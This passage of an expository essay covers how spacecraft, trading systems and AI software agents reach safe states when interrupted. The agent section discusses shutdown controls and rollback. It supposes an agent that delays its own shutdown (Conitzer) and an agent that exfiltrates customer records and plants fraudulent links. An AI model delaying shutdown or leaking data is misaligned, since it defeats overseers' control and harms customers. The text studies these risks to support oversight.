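The consequences of an interrupted burn also depend on the target. In 1998 a single unfiltered accelerometer reading cut short the arrival burn of NASA's NEAR spacecraft at the asteroid Eros. Its controllers made a second attempt too, and Lorenz notes that the asteroid's weak gravity made this easier.

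### Changing the fallback for critical events

Mission teams often suspend or replace the usual safe mode during events that cannot be postponed. When NASA's Cassini probe arrived at Saturn in 2004, it had to brake for 96 minutes. If its main engine had failed, the software would have switched to a spare and continued the burn. A similar instruction would have been less useful on Akatsuki, which had no second main engine.

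NASA's New Horizons probe had different fault responses for its approach to Pluto and for the flyby itself. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby, its main computer became overloaded and the probe went into safe mode. Engineers took about three days to return it to its planned work, with radio signals taking four and a half hours each way. The same response during the flyby could have lost most of the observations, because the probe could not slow down or come back. For the days around the flyby, the team had prepared an "encounter mode", in which the software would restart the computer after a fault and rejoin the timetable without waiting for instructions.

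The special response is riskier for the spacecraft than ordinary safe mode because the spacecraft may keep operating with a fault that should have stopped it. The risk is worth taking only while a delay would do more harm than the fault is likely to. Teams therefore have to decide when the special response begins and when ordinary safe mode returns, and make sure the software can determine which one applies.

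### Schiaparelli and the wrong altitude

Software on the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander misjudged which phase of the mission it was in. On 19 October 2016 the lander entered Mars's atmosphere and opened its parachute normally, about 12 km up. It was supposed to keep the parachute until it was a little over a kilometre from the ground, then fire its braking thrusters for about 30 seconds.

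According to the agency's inquiry, the opening parachute made the lander swing more sharply than its designers had expected. A rotation sensor reached the top of its range and stayed there for about a second. The software treated this maximum reading as a real, continuing rotation and used it to update its estimate of the lander's orientation. This made the estimate wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

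The error then spread to the altitude. The lander's radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle).

If the beam points straight down, the cosine is 1 and the altitude equals the distance. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so with the ground 3.7 km away, the formula gives an altitude of about −3.6 km, below the surface.

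Because of that number, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for only about three seconds and switched on equipment meant for use after landing. Each action would have been right at the proper height, but the lander was still about 3.7 km up. It fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

A fallback that depends on context is therefore only as reliable as the system's knowledge of that context. The radar had measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software corrupted that measurement by combining it with a bad one. A second radar would not have helped if both readings had passed through the same estimate of orientation.

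The inquiry recommended simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or an impossible drop from 3.7 km to below the ground in one second. Howard's team had made a similar check on STS-51-F when they compared a suspect temperature with other signs of the engine's health. If Schiaparelli's software had found its altitude implausible, it could have kept the parachute, which it could not reattach after release, while it tried to compute a better estimate.

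## Trading systems: halting, cancelling orders or orderly liquidation

A trading program can keep losing money after it halts, because halting does not sell what it has already bought. Traders call each holding a position. A long position gains when the price rises. A short position, usually created by selling borrowed shares that must be bought back later, gains when the price falls. A halted program that holds $50 million of shares still loses $1 million if they fall by 2%, and it no longer reacts to the fall.

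A hedge is a position that gains when another one loses. Margin is the collateral a trader deposits to cover possible losses. If losses reduce it too far, the broker or exchange asks for more, and can close the position if the trader does not pay. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. A trading program can exit a position only if someone is willing to take it, so liquidity limits which safe states the program can reach, much as speed and propellant did for the Shuttle.

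### What "stop" can mean

An instruction to stop a trading program could refer to any of four actions.

| Action | What it ends | What remains | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending orders | New orders | Orders already at the exchange, and all positions | The block itself |
| Cancel open orders | Trades from orders still waiting at the exchange | All positions | The connection to every exchange |
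| Hedge | Most of the exposure to price moves | The positions, the hedge and any mismatch between them | Correct records of positions, and a liquid market for the hedge |
| Liquidate | The positions | Any losses from closing them | Correct records of positions, and willing buyers or sellers |

Halting trading and cancelling open orders take milliseconds and are usually the right response to a software fault. But some open orders may be stop-losses, which sell a holding if its price falls to a set level, and cancelling everything removes that protection. The exchange may also fill an order while the cancellation is on its way, so the firm has to check afterwards what it holds.

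Hedging and liquidating both require new trades, and a program with wrong records can double its exposure while trying to remove it. A separate backup controller should therefore make these trades, using the exchange's or broker's records. A firm can reverse a mistaken trade only by making the opposite trade at the current price, whereas a software agent can sometimes restore what it changed.

### Closing a hedged book

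Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares long and $100 million of similar shares short. If the whole market falls by 1%, the fund loses $1 million on its long positions and gains about $1 million on its short positions. It can stop trading while it holds both without much immediate danger.

Now suppose a fault cuts the fund off from the broker that holds its short positions, and the trading program's fallback is to liquidate everything. The program sells the long positions but cannot buy back the short ones, which turns a nearly neutral portfolio into a $100 million short position. A 1% rise in the market would then cost the fund $1 million, so doing nothing would have been safer.

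If the program can trade both sides of a hedged position, it should close them in alternating slices. With slices of $5 million, no more than $5 million is ever unhedged, so a 1% move costs at most $50,000. The program should start each slice with the side that is harder to trade, because it can then trade the easier side quickly.

Holding the hedged book is not safe indefinitely either. The two groups of shares are similar but not identical, and their prices can drift apart. The fund may also face a margin call on its losing side while another broker holds its gains and will not release them in time.

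### How fast to sell

Selling quickly pushes the price down, and selling slowly gives the price more time to fall by itself. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this trade-off into a standard model. For a seller who disposes of a quantity *Q* evenly over a time *T*, its simplest version gives

impact cost = *ηQ*²/*T*

price risk = *σQ*√(*T*/3).

*η* measures how much selling faster lowers the price, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the daily price move. The seller trades *Q*/*T* shares a day, so each of the *Q* shares sells for *ηQ*/*T* less, which gives the first formula. In the second, uncertainty grows with the square root of time. The 3 appears because the holding shrinks steadily to zero, so the square of the fraction still held averages one third.

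For example, a trading system might hold a million shares at $50 each. The price typically moves by $1 a day, and selling at a rate of a million shares a day lowers the price received by 10 cents.

| Time taken | Impact cost | Price risk |
|---|---|---|
| One trading day | $100,000 | $577,000 |
| A quarter of a day | $400,000 | $289,000 |

Selling four times as fast quadruples the impact cost and halves the price risk. The impact cost is a loss the seller should expect, while the price risk is the typical size of a possible gain or loss. Almgren and Chriss therefore describe a frontier of strategies, each with the lowest expected cost for a given level of uncertainty, and the seller has to choose among them. A firm that a bad day could bankrupt should sell faster than one with plenty of capital.

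If the seller weighs a dollar of price risk the same as a dollar of cost, the best time to take over the sale is (2√3 *ηQ*/*σ*)^(2/3), or about half a day in this example. A panic that doubled both *η* and *σ* would leave that time unchanged but double both the cost and the risk. If buyers disappeared, and *η* rose tenfold while *σ* only doubled, the best time would nearly triple. A fallback that always sells everything within five minutes would do the most harm then.

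The simple version assumes that *η* stays constant during the sale and ignores any lasting effect on the price. A seller who wants to reduce risk can also do better by selling faster at the start, when the holding is largest. The model is still useful for choosing a liquidation time in advance, provided the designers test it with both everyday and crisis values of *η* and *σ*.

### Knight Capital

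On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order system left Knight Capital, a US broker, with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once activated that function. The function no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after Knight had filled the customers' requests.

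In about 45 minutes, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The systems had sent 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would probably have acted within the first second or so.

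Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its staff looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers. The fault was in the old code, so this rollback, a common response to a bad update, made those servers run the old function too. Disconnecting all eight servers would not have required finding the cause.

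Stopping the orders left Knight with about $3.5 billion of long positions in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of short positions in 74. On paper these nearly offset each other, so a 1% fall in the whole market would have cost Knight only about $3.5 million. But Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined positions. The SEC did not break down that loss, but Knight's own trading had probably moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. If a program pushes up the prices of shares it buys and pushes down the prices of shares it sells, both groups lose money when prices return to normal, even if the positions are hedged against moves in the whole market.

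### What the rules require of kill switches

A kill switch immediately stops a firm's automated trading. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, focuses on automatic limits rather than a kill switch. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders of the wrong price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

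Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under Rule 15c3-5, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. The law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. They must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that they can stop one program without stopping the rest.

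These American and European provisions cover the first two actions in the table but leave the firm to plan for the positions it still holds. A crude kill switch can make those positions harder to manage by blocking the orders needed to hedge or sell them. A better design blocks orders that would increase a position and lets a separate, trusted program send orders that reduce it.

### Two defaults at clearing houses

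Clearing houses have detailed plans for taking over the positions of a member that fails to pay. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so each loss on one side matches a gain on the other. If a member fails to pay, the clearing house still owes the traders on the winning side, and it has to hedge or liquidate the failed member's positions before the losses on them exceed the margin the member deposited.

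When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet took on 66,390 of its interest-rate swaps, contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. The swaps had a total notional value, the sum on which interest is calculated, of $9 trillion, but the amount at risk was far smaller.

LCH.Clearnet declared Lehman in default at 9:15 on Monday 15 September 2008. By 9:40, six traders from member banks were hedging Lehman's interest rate swaps under a prior arrangement with the clearing house, according to de Terán (2008) in *Financial News*. They reviewed the risk daily and added hedges as markets moved. The clearing house then auctioned the hedged swaps to its members between 24 September and 3 October, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). CCP Global's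 *The Lehman Case* reports that about $700 million, or 35%, of the $2 billion initial margin was used. Neither the clearing house nor its other members lost money.

Lehman's futures were harder to deal with because some of its customers' positions were mixed with its own. Staff could hedge against overall market moves, but could not yet tell which positions to sell and which to transfer to the customers' new brokers. Lehman's administrators first gave them coded printouts instead of usable digital records, and sorting this out took about 36 hours. De Terán quotes the chief executive, Roger Liddell, as doubting they would have had that time without collateral from a wide range of markets. Hedging early let staff wait for better information instead of closing every position, which would have left many customers unhedged.

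The disposal of Lehman's positions was less smooth elsewhere. Varma's *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges* notes that the Chicago exchange CME had to pay the dealer that took Lehman's interest-rate positions about 1.5 times the collateral held against them. Surplus collateral from Lehman's other positions helped prevent a large loss. Varma could not tell whether the shortfall was caused by too little margin, extreme price moves or a panicked sale.

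Ten years after Lehman's collapse, a single trader caused more trouble for Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden than Lehman had caused in London. Einar Aas had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 they moved apart by 17 times the usual daily change, and Aas could not pay the extra margin. Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default the next morning and invited four of the market's 166 members to a closed auction of his positions. The loss exceeded Aas's collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of this and took the other €107 million from a fund that its other members had financed, as FIA's *Deconstructing default* reports.

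| | LCH.Clearnet, 2008 | Nasdaq Clearing, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | $9 trillion of swaps, fairly balanced, in an even larger market | Electricity futures, concentrated in a small market |
| Hedging | Began within half an hour | Through an auction over two days |
| Positions gone | After 18 days | After about nine months |
| Result | Used about a third of the margin | Lost €114 million beyond the collateral |

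*Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (BIS Quarterly Review, 2018) attributes the difference mainly to liquidity and concentration. In the notation above, Aas's *Q* was large for the market, so *η* was high. Nasdaq Clearing had not charged extra margin for this. It had also given Aas a 50% margin discount because German and Nordic prices tended to move together, and the position failed because they stopped doing so.

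Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) says the closed auction was meant to avoid extreme market moves. If 166 traders learn that a huge position is for sale, they may trade against it before the auction, but with only four bidders, the price may be poor. Nobody can know whether a wider auction would have cost less.

Nasdaq Clearing's auction left Aas's positions unsold and created a second portfolio that roughly mirrored them. The clearing house held both until June 2019. It announced that it had "closed out" Aas's portfolio, but Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, disagreed in its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021). Nasdaq Clearing argued that the hedge was perfect and that it was waiting for a good time to transfer the contracts. Finansinspektionen replied that the two portfolios had different terms and payment dates, so some risk remained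 and lasted longer than the rules allowed. The clearing house's own plans had assumed that closing most of these contracts would take two to four days.

The regulator's argument is stronger, because members who read "closed out" would have believed the exposure was over. The regulator imposed a fine of 300 million kronor for this and other failings, and a Stockholm court upheld it, according to PostTrade 360.

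"Orderly liquidation" here means closing positions at a pace and in an order that limit losses and market disturbance. Lawyers also use the term for winding up a failing financial firm. Title II of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation "orderly liquidation authority" to take charge of such a firm and wind it up, a process that covers the whole company, including its debts, subsidiaries and creditors' claims. Lehman failed before the Act and went through ordinary bankruptcy. LCH.Clearnet disposed of Lehman's swaps in 18 days, but CCP Global notes that settling the bank's privately traded derivatives took several years.

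### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges liquidate losing positions automatically, within seconds and without a default committee. Much of their trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. A trader can put up $1,000 of margin for a $10,000 position. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example in which the exchange closes such a position after a 9% fall, when the trader has lost $900 and has $100 left. If the price falls 12% before the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200 and somebody else has to cover the remaining $200.

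Forced liquidation is a reasonable fail-safe for one account, but it can be dangerous when thousands of accounts trigger it at once, as when a fleet of cars stops together. Each forced sale lowers the price, which can push the next account over its limit. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to 2%. If it causes another 0.9%, the total reaches 10%. At 1% or more, the cascade stops only when the vulnerable positions are gone or new buyers arrive.

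On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to $104,000 within hours, and some smaller coins lost up to 80%, according to Hauzen's *Binance's Role In The 10 October 2025 Crypto Crash* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tariff Threat Triggers Record $19 Billion in Crypto Liquidations* reports that exchanges liquidated the positions of more than 1.6 million traders, including about $7 billion in a single hour. The $19 billion total is a minimum, according to Proof of Talk's account of a Financial Stability Institute paper, because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. About $17 billion of the total was in long positions, so most of the forced trades were sales in a falling market.

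Buyers were leaving at the same time. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured how many participants were effectively providing liquidity for each coin. The average fell from 8.7 at 18:00 UTC to 2.8 at 21:00, and at the worst point 73% of the coins had fewer than three. The exchanges' liquidation rules therefore forced the fastest selling when *η* was highest. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) also points out that crypto markets trade around the clock without the automatic pauses that stock exchanges use. A pause would have given buyers time to return, but it would also have kept traders in their positions until trading resumed.

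Some liquidations may have been triggered in error. Binance valued some collateral at the prices on its own market. The coin USDe, designed to stay at $1, fell to $0.65 there while it remained near $1 on other exchanges. Traders who had used it as margin appeared to have too little, so Binance liquidated their positions. The law firm Hauzen reports unproven allegations that attackers caused the drop deliberately. Using prices from several exchanges would have been a simple plausibility check, like the one the Schiaparelli lander lacked.

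A year after the crash, borrowing had returned to nearly its earlier level. COINTURK's *Bitcoin'de geçen ekimin gölgesi* reports that open Bitcoin futures amounted to 3.2% of the coin's market value in October 2026, compared with 3.7% before the crash. However, at that point a 1% fall in Bitcoin triggered about $248 million of forced sales of long positions, roughly a ninth of the 2025 figure. That comparison comes from a day when Bitcoin fell by only about 2%, so it is weak evidence of how the market would respond to a much larger shock.

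### Auto-deleveraging

Most crypto exchanges use auto-deleveraging when they cannot sell a bankrupt trader's position at a price that covers the loss and their insurance fund is too small to make up the difference. The exchange forcibly closes profitable positions on the opposite side of the market. For example, when a long position goes bankrupt, the exchange makes traders with short positions buy it at a price that leaves the exchange solvent. Those traders keep the profit made up to that price but lose the position.

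The usual rule ranks traders by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage, the size of a position relative to the trader's own money in it. The exchange closes positions in that order until it has closed enough. On 10 October 2025, the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, affecting more than 19,000 accounts, according to Chitra.

The main argument for auto-deleveraging is that the exchange survives and follows a rule it has published in advance. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the London Metal Exchange in March 2022. When nickel prices soared, that exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made, which led to lawsuits and lasting damage to confidence. Losing a profitable position is not always bad for the trader either. The paper cites an analysis showing that Hyperliquid closed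 many short positions near the bottom of the market, just before prices recovered. But it closed positions in several waves, so the result depended heavily on a trader's place in the queue.

The most serious objection concerns hedged traders. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, may hold coins on one exchange and an equal short position on another. If the second exchange closes the short, the firm is left with unhedged coins in a crash. This is the same problem as in the $100 million example, except that here the exchange has closed one side of the book. The firm may then sell its coins or stop trading, and either response reduces liquidity further. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* reports that BitMEX, the exchange that introduced the ranking formula, blamed such an "ADL Feedback Loop" for heavy losses among market makers.

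Chitra adds that the system encourages recklessness, since traders can take bigger risks if successful traders will cover the worst losses. He also estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover a shortfall of about $100 million. The exact amount is uncertain because Chitra reconstructed the event from public data and revised his method after criticism.

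Better rules could reduce some of this harm. Campbell and colleagues propose gradually trimming the most leveraged positions until their leverage is equal. Suppose three traders each have $1 million of their own money behind short positions of $10 million, $8 million and $3 million, with the same percentage profit, and the exchange must close $6 million. The usual queue takes all $6 million from the first trader and leaves the second with leverage of eight. The proposed rule takes $4 million from the first and $2 million from the second, so nobody's leverage exceeds six. Chitra favours cutting everyone's profits in proportion, which he considers fairest. The first proposal aims to minimise the exchange's risk of further losses, while the second aims to share the existing loss.

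For accounts that hold several coins, Campbell and colleagues' method also reduces hedged portfolios less than unhedged ones. It can account only for hedges visible to the exchange, so a market maker that holds its offsetting positions elsewhere would get no credit for them. Such a firm should treat the forced closure of one side as a foreseeable fault, check for it continuously, and be ready to replace the lost hedge or reduce the other side.

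## AI software agents: stopping in the middle of a task

An AI software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as by editing a database, running programs or sending email. Ending the agent's process stops it from choosing new actions, but the effects of what it has already done remain. A killed agent may leave a database half updated, or a lock that keeps other programs out of a file. Its passwords and access tokens may still work, jobs it scheduled will still run, and messages it sent are already in other people's inboxes.

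Unlike a car or a rocket, software can often restore an earlier state exactly. An agent may therefore be able to reach a safe state by going back, as well as by stopping or carrying on.

### What keeps running after the agent stops

The usual signs that an agent has stopped can all be misleading. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker program on another machine can still act on it and complete the reservation.

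Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at each provider that rejects any further action under the cancelled authority. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the controller only cancelled the task, and when it withdrew the agent's authority without setting up fences. Adding the fences blocked it. Their final check has three possible results: no further action is possible, some still is, or the evidence is insufficient. An operator should treat the third result as a failure to stop.

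Stopping an agent can even trigger a new job. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a program that launches a job if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The shutdown controller has to disable that job before it stops the agent. If the agent runs a service that people need, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Both precautions require a record of every task the agent has started, scheduled or delegated, and the agent must not be able to alter that record.

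Common tools for building agents offer much less. According to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026), A2A, a protocol agents use to assign tasks to one another, attempts to cancel a task but does not guarantee success. CrewAI, a framework for running teams of agents, has limits on time and number of steps but no stop command.

An agent can still act while it is paused for approval. Some frameworks have an approval gate, which holds an agent until a person approves its next step. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested four designs with such a gate, using agents that ran two steps in parallel. In all four, one step could take effect while the other was waiting for approval. The effect happened before the framework returned control to anyone, so a faster reviewer could not have prevented it.

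### Candidate states for an interrupted agent

| Candidate | What it needs | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Killed at once | A switch the agent cannot control | A half-finished step would do harm, or people depend on the agent |
| Paused with read-only access | A block on every kind of write | The agent may be leaking what it reads, or holds locks that others need |
| Rolled back to a checkpoint | A trustworthy saved copy | Other people or programs have already relied on the changes |
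| Finished to the next consistent point | An agent that still works properly, and a time limit | The next step is itself the danger |
| Handed to a person | Someone available who can see what has happened | Harm grows faster than a person can respond |

A consistent point is a moment when the data make sense as a whole. An agent recording a transfer of stock between two warehouses may have subtracted 50 boxes from one without yet adding them to the other. Killing the agent then would leave the records 50 boxes short, whereas letting it finish takes a fraction of a second and leaves them correct.

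Finishing the task is the worst choice if the next step deletes the backups, pays a fraudulent invoice or publishes customers' data. An agent under suspicion also should not decide how much more work it needs to do. Conitzer (2026) warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that an AI trained to complete every objective might delay its own shutdown until it had finished its other work, perhaps making major changes first. A separate controller should therefore define in advance the consistent point at which the agent must stop, and kill the agent if it does not reach that point within a fixed time.

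A pause is the easiest state to reverse, which makes it a good response to an unreliable alarm. But it becomes riskier the longer it lasts, because the agent's locks block other work, its tokens expire and the data it has read go out of date. Read-only access can also be harmful, since an agent that can read a customer list and still reach the internet can send the list to outsiders.

### How software makes a step safe to interrupt

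An atomic transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. The program opens the transaction, makes its changes and then commits them. If the program stops before the commit, the database discards the changes. Putting both halves of the stock transfer in one transaction would prevent the 50 boxes from disappearing. But very large transactions are impractical because they can hold locks for hours and lose all their work if they fail near the end.

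A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. An agent's checkpoint has to cover the agent's surroundings as well as its memory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always roll back the agent's memory but can reverse only some of its effects on the world. If the memory is rolled back and the effects are not, an agent restored to the moment before it sent an email will send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and checking it before the restored agent retries anything.

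A step is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. "Set the balance to $80" is idempotent, but "subtract $20" is not. If a connection fails after the agent sends an instruction but before it receives a reply, the agent cannot tell whether the instruction worked. If the step is idempotent, the agent can repeat it. Many payment services make requests repeatable by attaching a unique key to each one and ignoring any repeat of that key.

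In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga" for long jobs that no single transaction can cover. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a saga as a chain of small transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each with a compensating action *C*ᵢ that counteracts it. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

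In their example, an agent has to book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. The traveller may still have to pay three cancellation fees. A compensating action therefore leads to an acceptable state, which may differ from the original one. Other people can also see the intermediate states of a saga, so the last room in the Berlin hotel may look taken for an hour before the system cancels the booking.

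Rolling back can damage later work too. If one agent corrects a price and another uses it to send a quotation, restoring the old price makes the quotation wrong. *DART* (2026) therefore checks whether a rollback would break work that other steps have already committed, and concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient for recovery.

### Effects that nothing can undo

An agent cannot recall information it has disclosed, and a correction does not unsend an email. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment but does not recover a sale that the customer lost while the account was empty. Deleted data are gone unless somebody kept a copy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, notes that payments, messages and deletions often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own the systems it has changed. Only 27 of the 435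 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

The best protection is to delay external actions such as sending emails. *Cordon* (2026) holds them in a waiting area while the agent works and releases them only after the whole task passes its checks. If an operator stops the agent before then, the system discards the waiting actions and restores the local data. Once the actions have been released, the system can only record them or compensate for them.

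An agent that delays its irreversible actions can still leave a task half done, because the task may need two of them, such as a payment through one company and a message through another. No general mechanism can guarantee that either both happen or neither does, so if the second fails after the first has gone through, someone has to deal with the result.

### Stopping after 6,000 of 10,000 records

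Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 100. It copies each record, marks the original as moved and queues an email telling the customer to log in to the new system. The company made a backup before the job began. After an hour the agent has moved 6,000 records and started the next batch. The mail service has sent 2,000 of the emails, and 4,000 are waiting.

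| Option | Network fault | Suspected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill at once | Acceptable if each batch is one transaction | Right, together with revoking its credentials and freezing the email queue |
| Pause with read-only access | Best, if the outage is short | Too weak, because the agent can still read customers' data |
| Roll back all 6,000 records | Wasteful, and makes 2,000 emails false | Possibly right later, from the original backup |
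| Finish the job | Right once the network returns | Wrong, because it exposes another 4,000 customers |
| Hand to a person | Needed only if the outage drags on | Needed, after the agent has stopped |

If the network between the databases has failed, nothing suggests that the 6,000 moved records are wrong. The agent should pause and continue from its last checkpoint when the connection returns. It may have to repeat a batch, but copying a record twice under the same customer number does no harm. The emails need unique keys so that the mail service discards duplicates. The 4,000 waiting emails can go out during the pause, provided customers can reach the new system, because the information in them is correct.

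Rolling everything back after the network fault would create new problems. It would leave 2,000 customers with instructions to use a system that no longer held their records. Any customer who had already changed an address there would lose the change.

Suppose a runtime monitor finds that the agent has been sending records to an unknown server. A trusted controller should cut off the agent's network access and credentials, freeze the email queue, disable the agent's scheduled jobs and end its process, keeping a copy of its memory and logs for investigators. If the controller only ended the process, the mail service would still send the 4,000 waiting emails, and the agent might have put a fraudulent link in them.

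People should then compare the moved records with the backup rather than the agent's checkpoints, which are less trustworthy because the misbehaviour may have begun before the agent saved them. Meanwhile, the company can serve all 10,000 customers from a restored copy of the old database and check by hand any changes customers made in the new one. It also has to contact the 2,000 customers who received emails and warn everyone whose data left the company, since a rollback can't retrieve that data.

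Usually the operator does not know whether an alarm is real. Suppose that killing the agent in the middle of a batch means two hours of staff time to repair the records, while letting it finish requires no extra work if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, finishing exposes another 100 customers, each of whom takes an hour of staff time to protect. The expected staff time from finishing is 100*p* hours, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, so killing the agent is better whenever *p* is above 2%. If each batch is a single transaction, the database automatically discards the unfinished part, so no repair is needed and the operator can act on much weaker evidence.

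Restarting the same agent afterwards carries a further risk. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, notes that blocking a harmful event does not show that its cause has been fixed. For example, a bad instruction in the agent's saved memory could take effect again days later.

### Experiments on undo, rollback and interruption

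The clearest evidence that undo helps an agent comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a system in which several language-model agents repair faults in cloud services. It saves the state before each repair attempt, which can contain up to 20 commands, and scores the severity of the fault as

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × lost capacity,

where the *w*s are weights. If the repair leaves the severity no higher than before, the system keeps it. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands in order. The system rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

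The researchers tested it on 13 repair problems with the language model GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15%) |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. The sample was small, at 13 problems, but the difference was large. Undoing and retrying took more than 13 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

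The severity scores also show why it matters when an agent stops. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. Killing the agent at 18 would leave the service worse off than if the agent had never started.

When some of an agent's actions are irreversible, the system needs to delay those actions as well as undo the others. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses what it can and holds back emails and payments until the task is settled. The researchers compared it with simplified versions of other methods on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop, giving every tool call a 30% chance of failing. Their system completed 17 tasks cleanly (57%), while six of the alternatives completed between 0 and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did almost as well as their system,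 with 16 tasks.

A second test separated those two methods. The researchers interrupted tasks 500 times in situations where a waiting email should not go out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Holding emails until the task is settled | 0 |
| The same, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

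The saga failed because its compensating actions ran after the emails had been sent, and replaying from a checkpoint sent some of them again. Holding the emails worked only when someone had labelled the email tool correctly. Two other methods that held emails back also scored zero, so the result supports holding emails back in general more than it supports this particular system.

Asking the agent to undo its own work is less promising. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer could return it to an earlier state, and found that even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had limited ability to do so. It attributes this to developers training agents to complete tasks, which rarely requires them to go backwards. Newer models may do better. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions. Restoring a saved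 copy of the old instructions brought back the old behaviour, but asking a model to write an undo without seeing the old instructions did not. That comparison included only three undos, all very similar.

Agents can also lose track of constraints that an undo or a new plan must meet. Chang and Geng gave language models a family dinner to organise and then delayed one guest's flight. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, although the instructions required someone to stay with it. Chang and Geng's system stores such constraints outside the model, along with the details needed to cancel each booking. The tests, run in March 2025, covered only four planning problems and the results are mostly descriptive, so they illustrate the problem but give limited evidence of how well the system solves it.

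A prepared rollback can also fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm and tried to restore the old version when the new one misbehaved. This succeeded in 79.8% of cases, so an operator needs another fallback for the rest.

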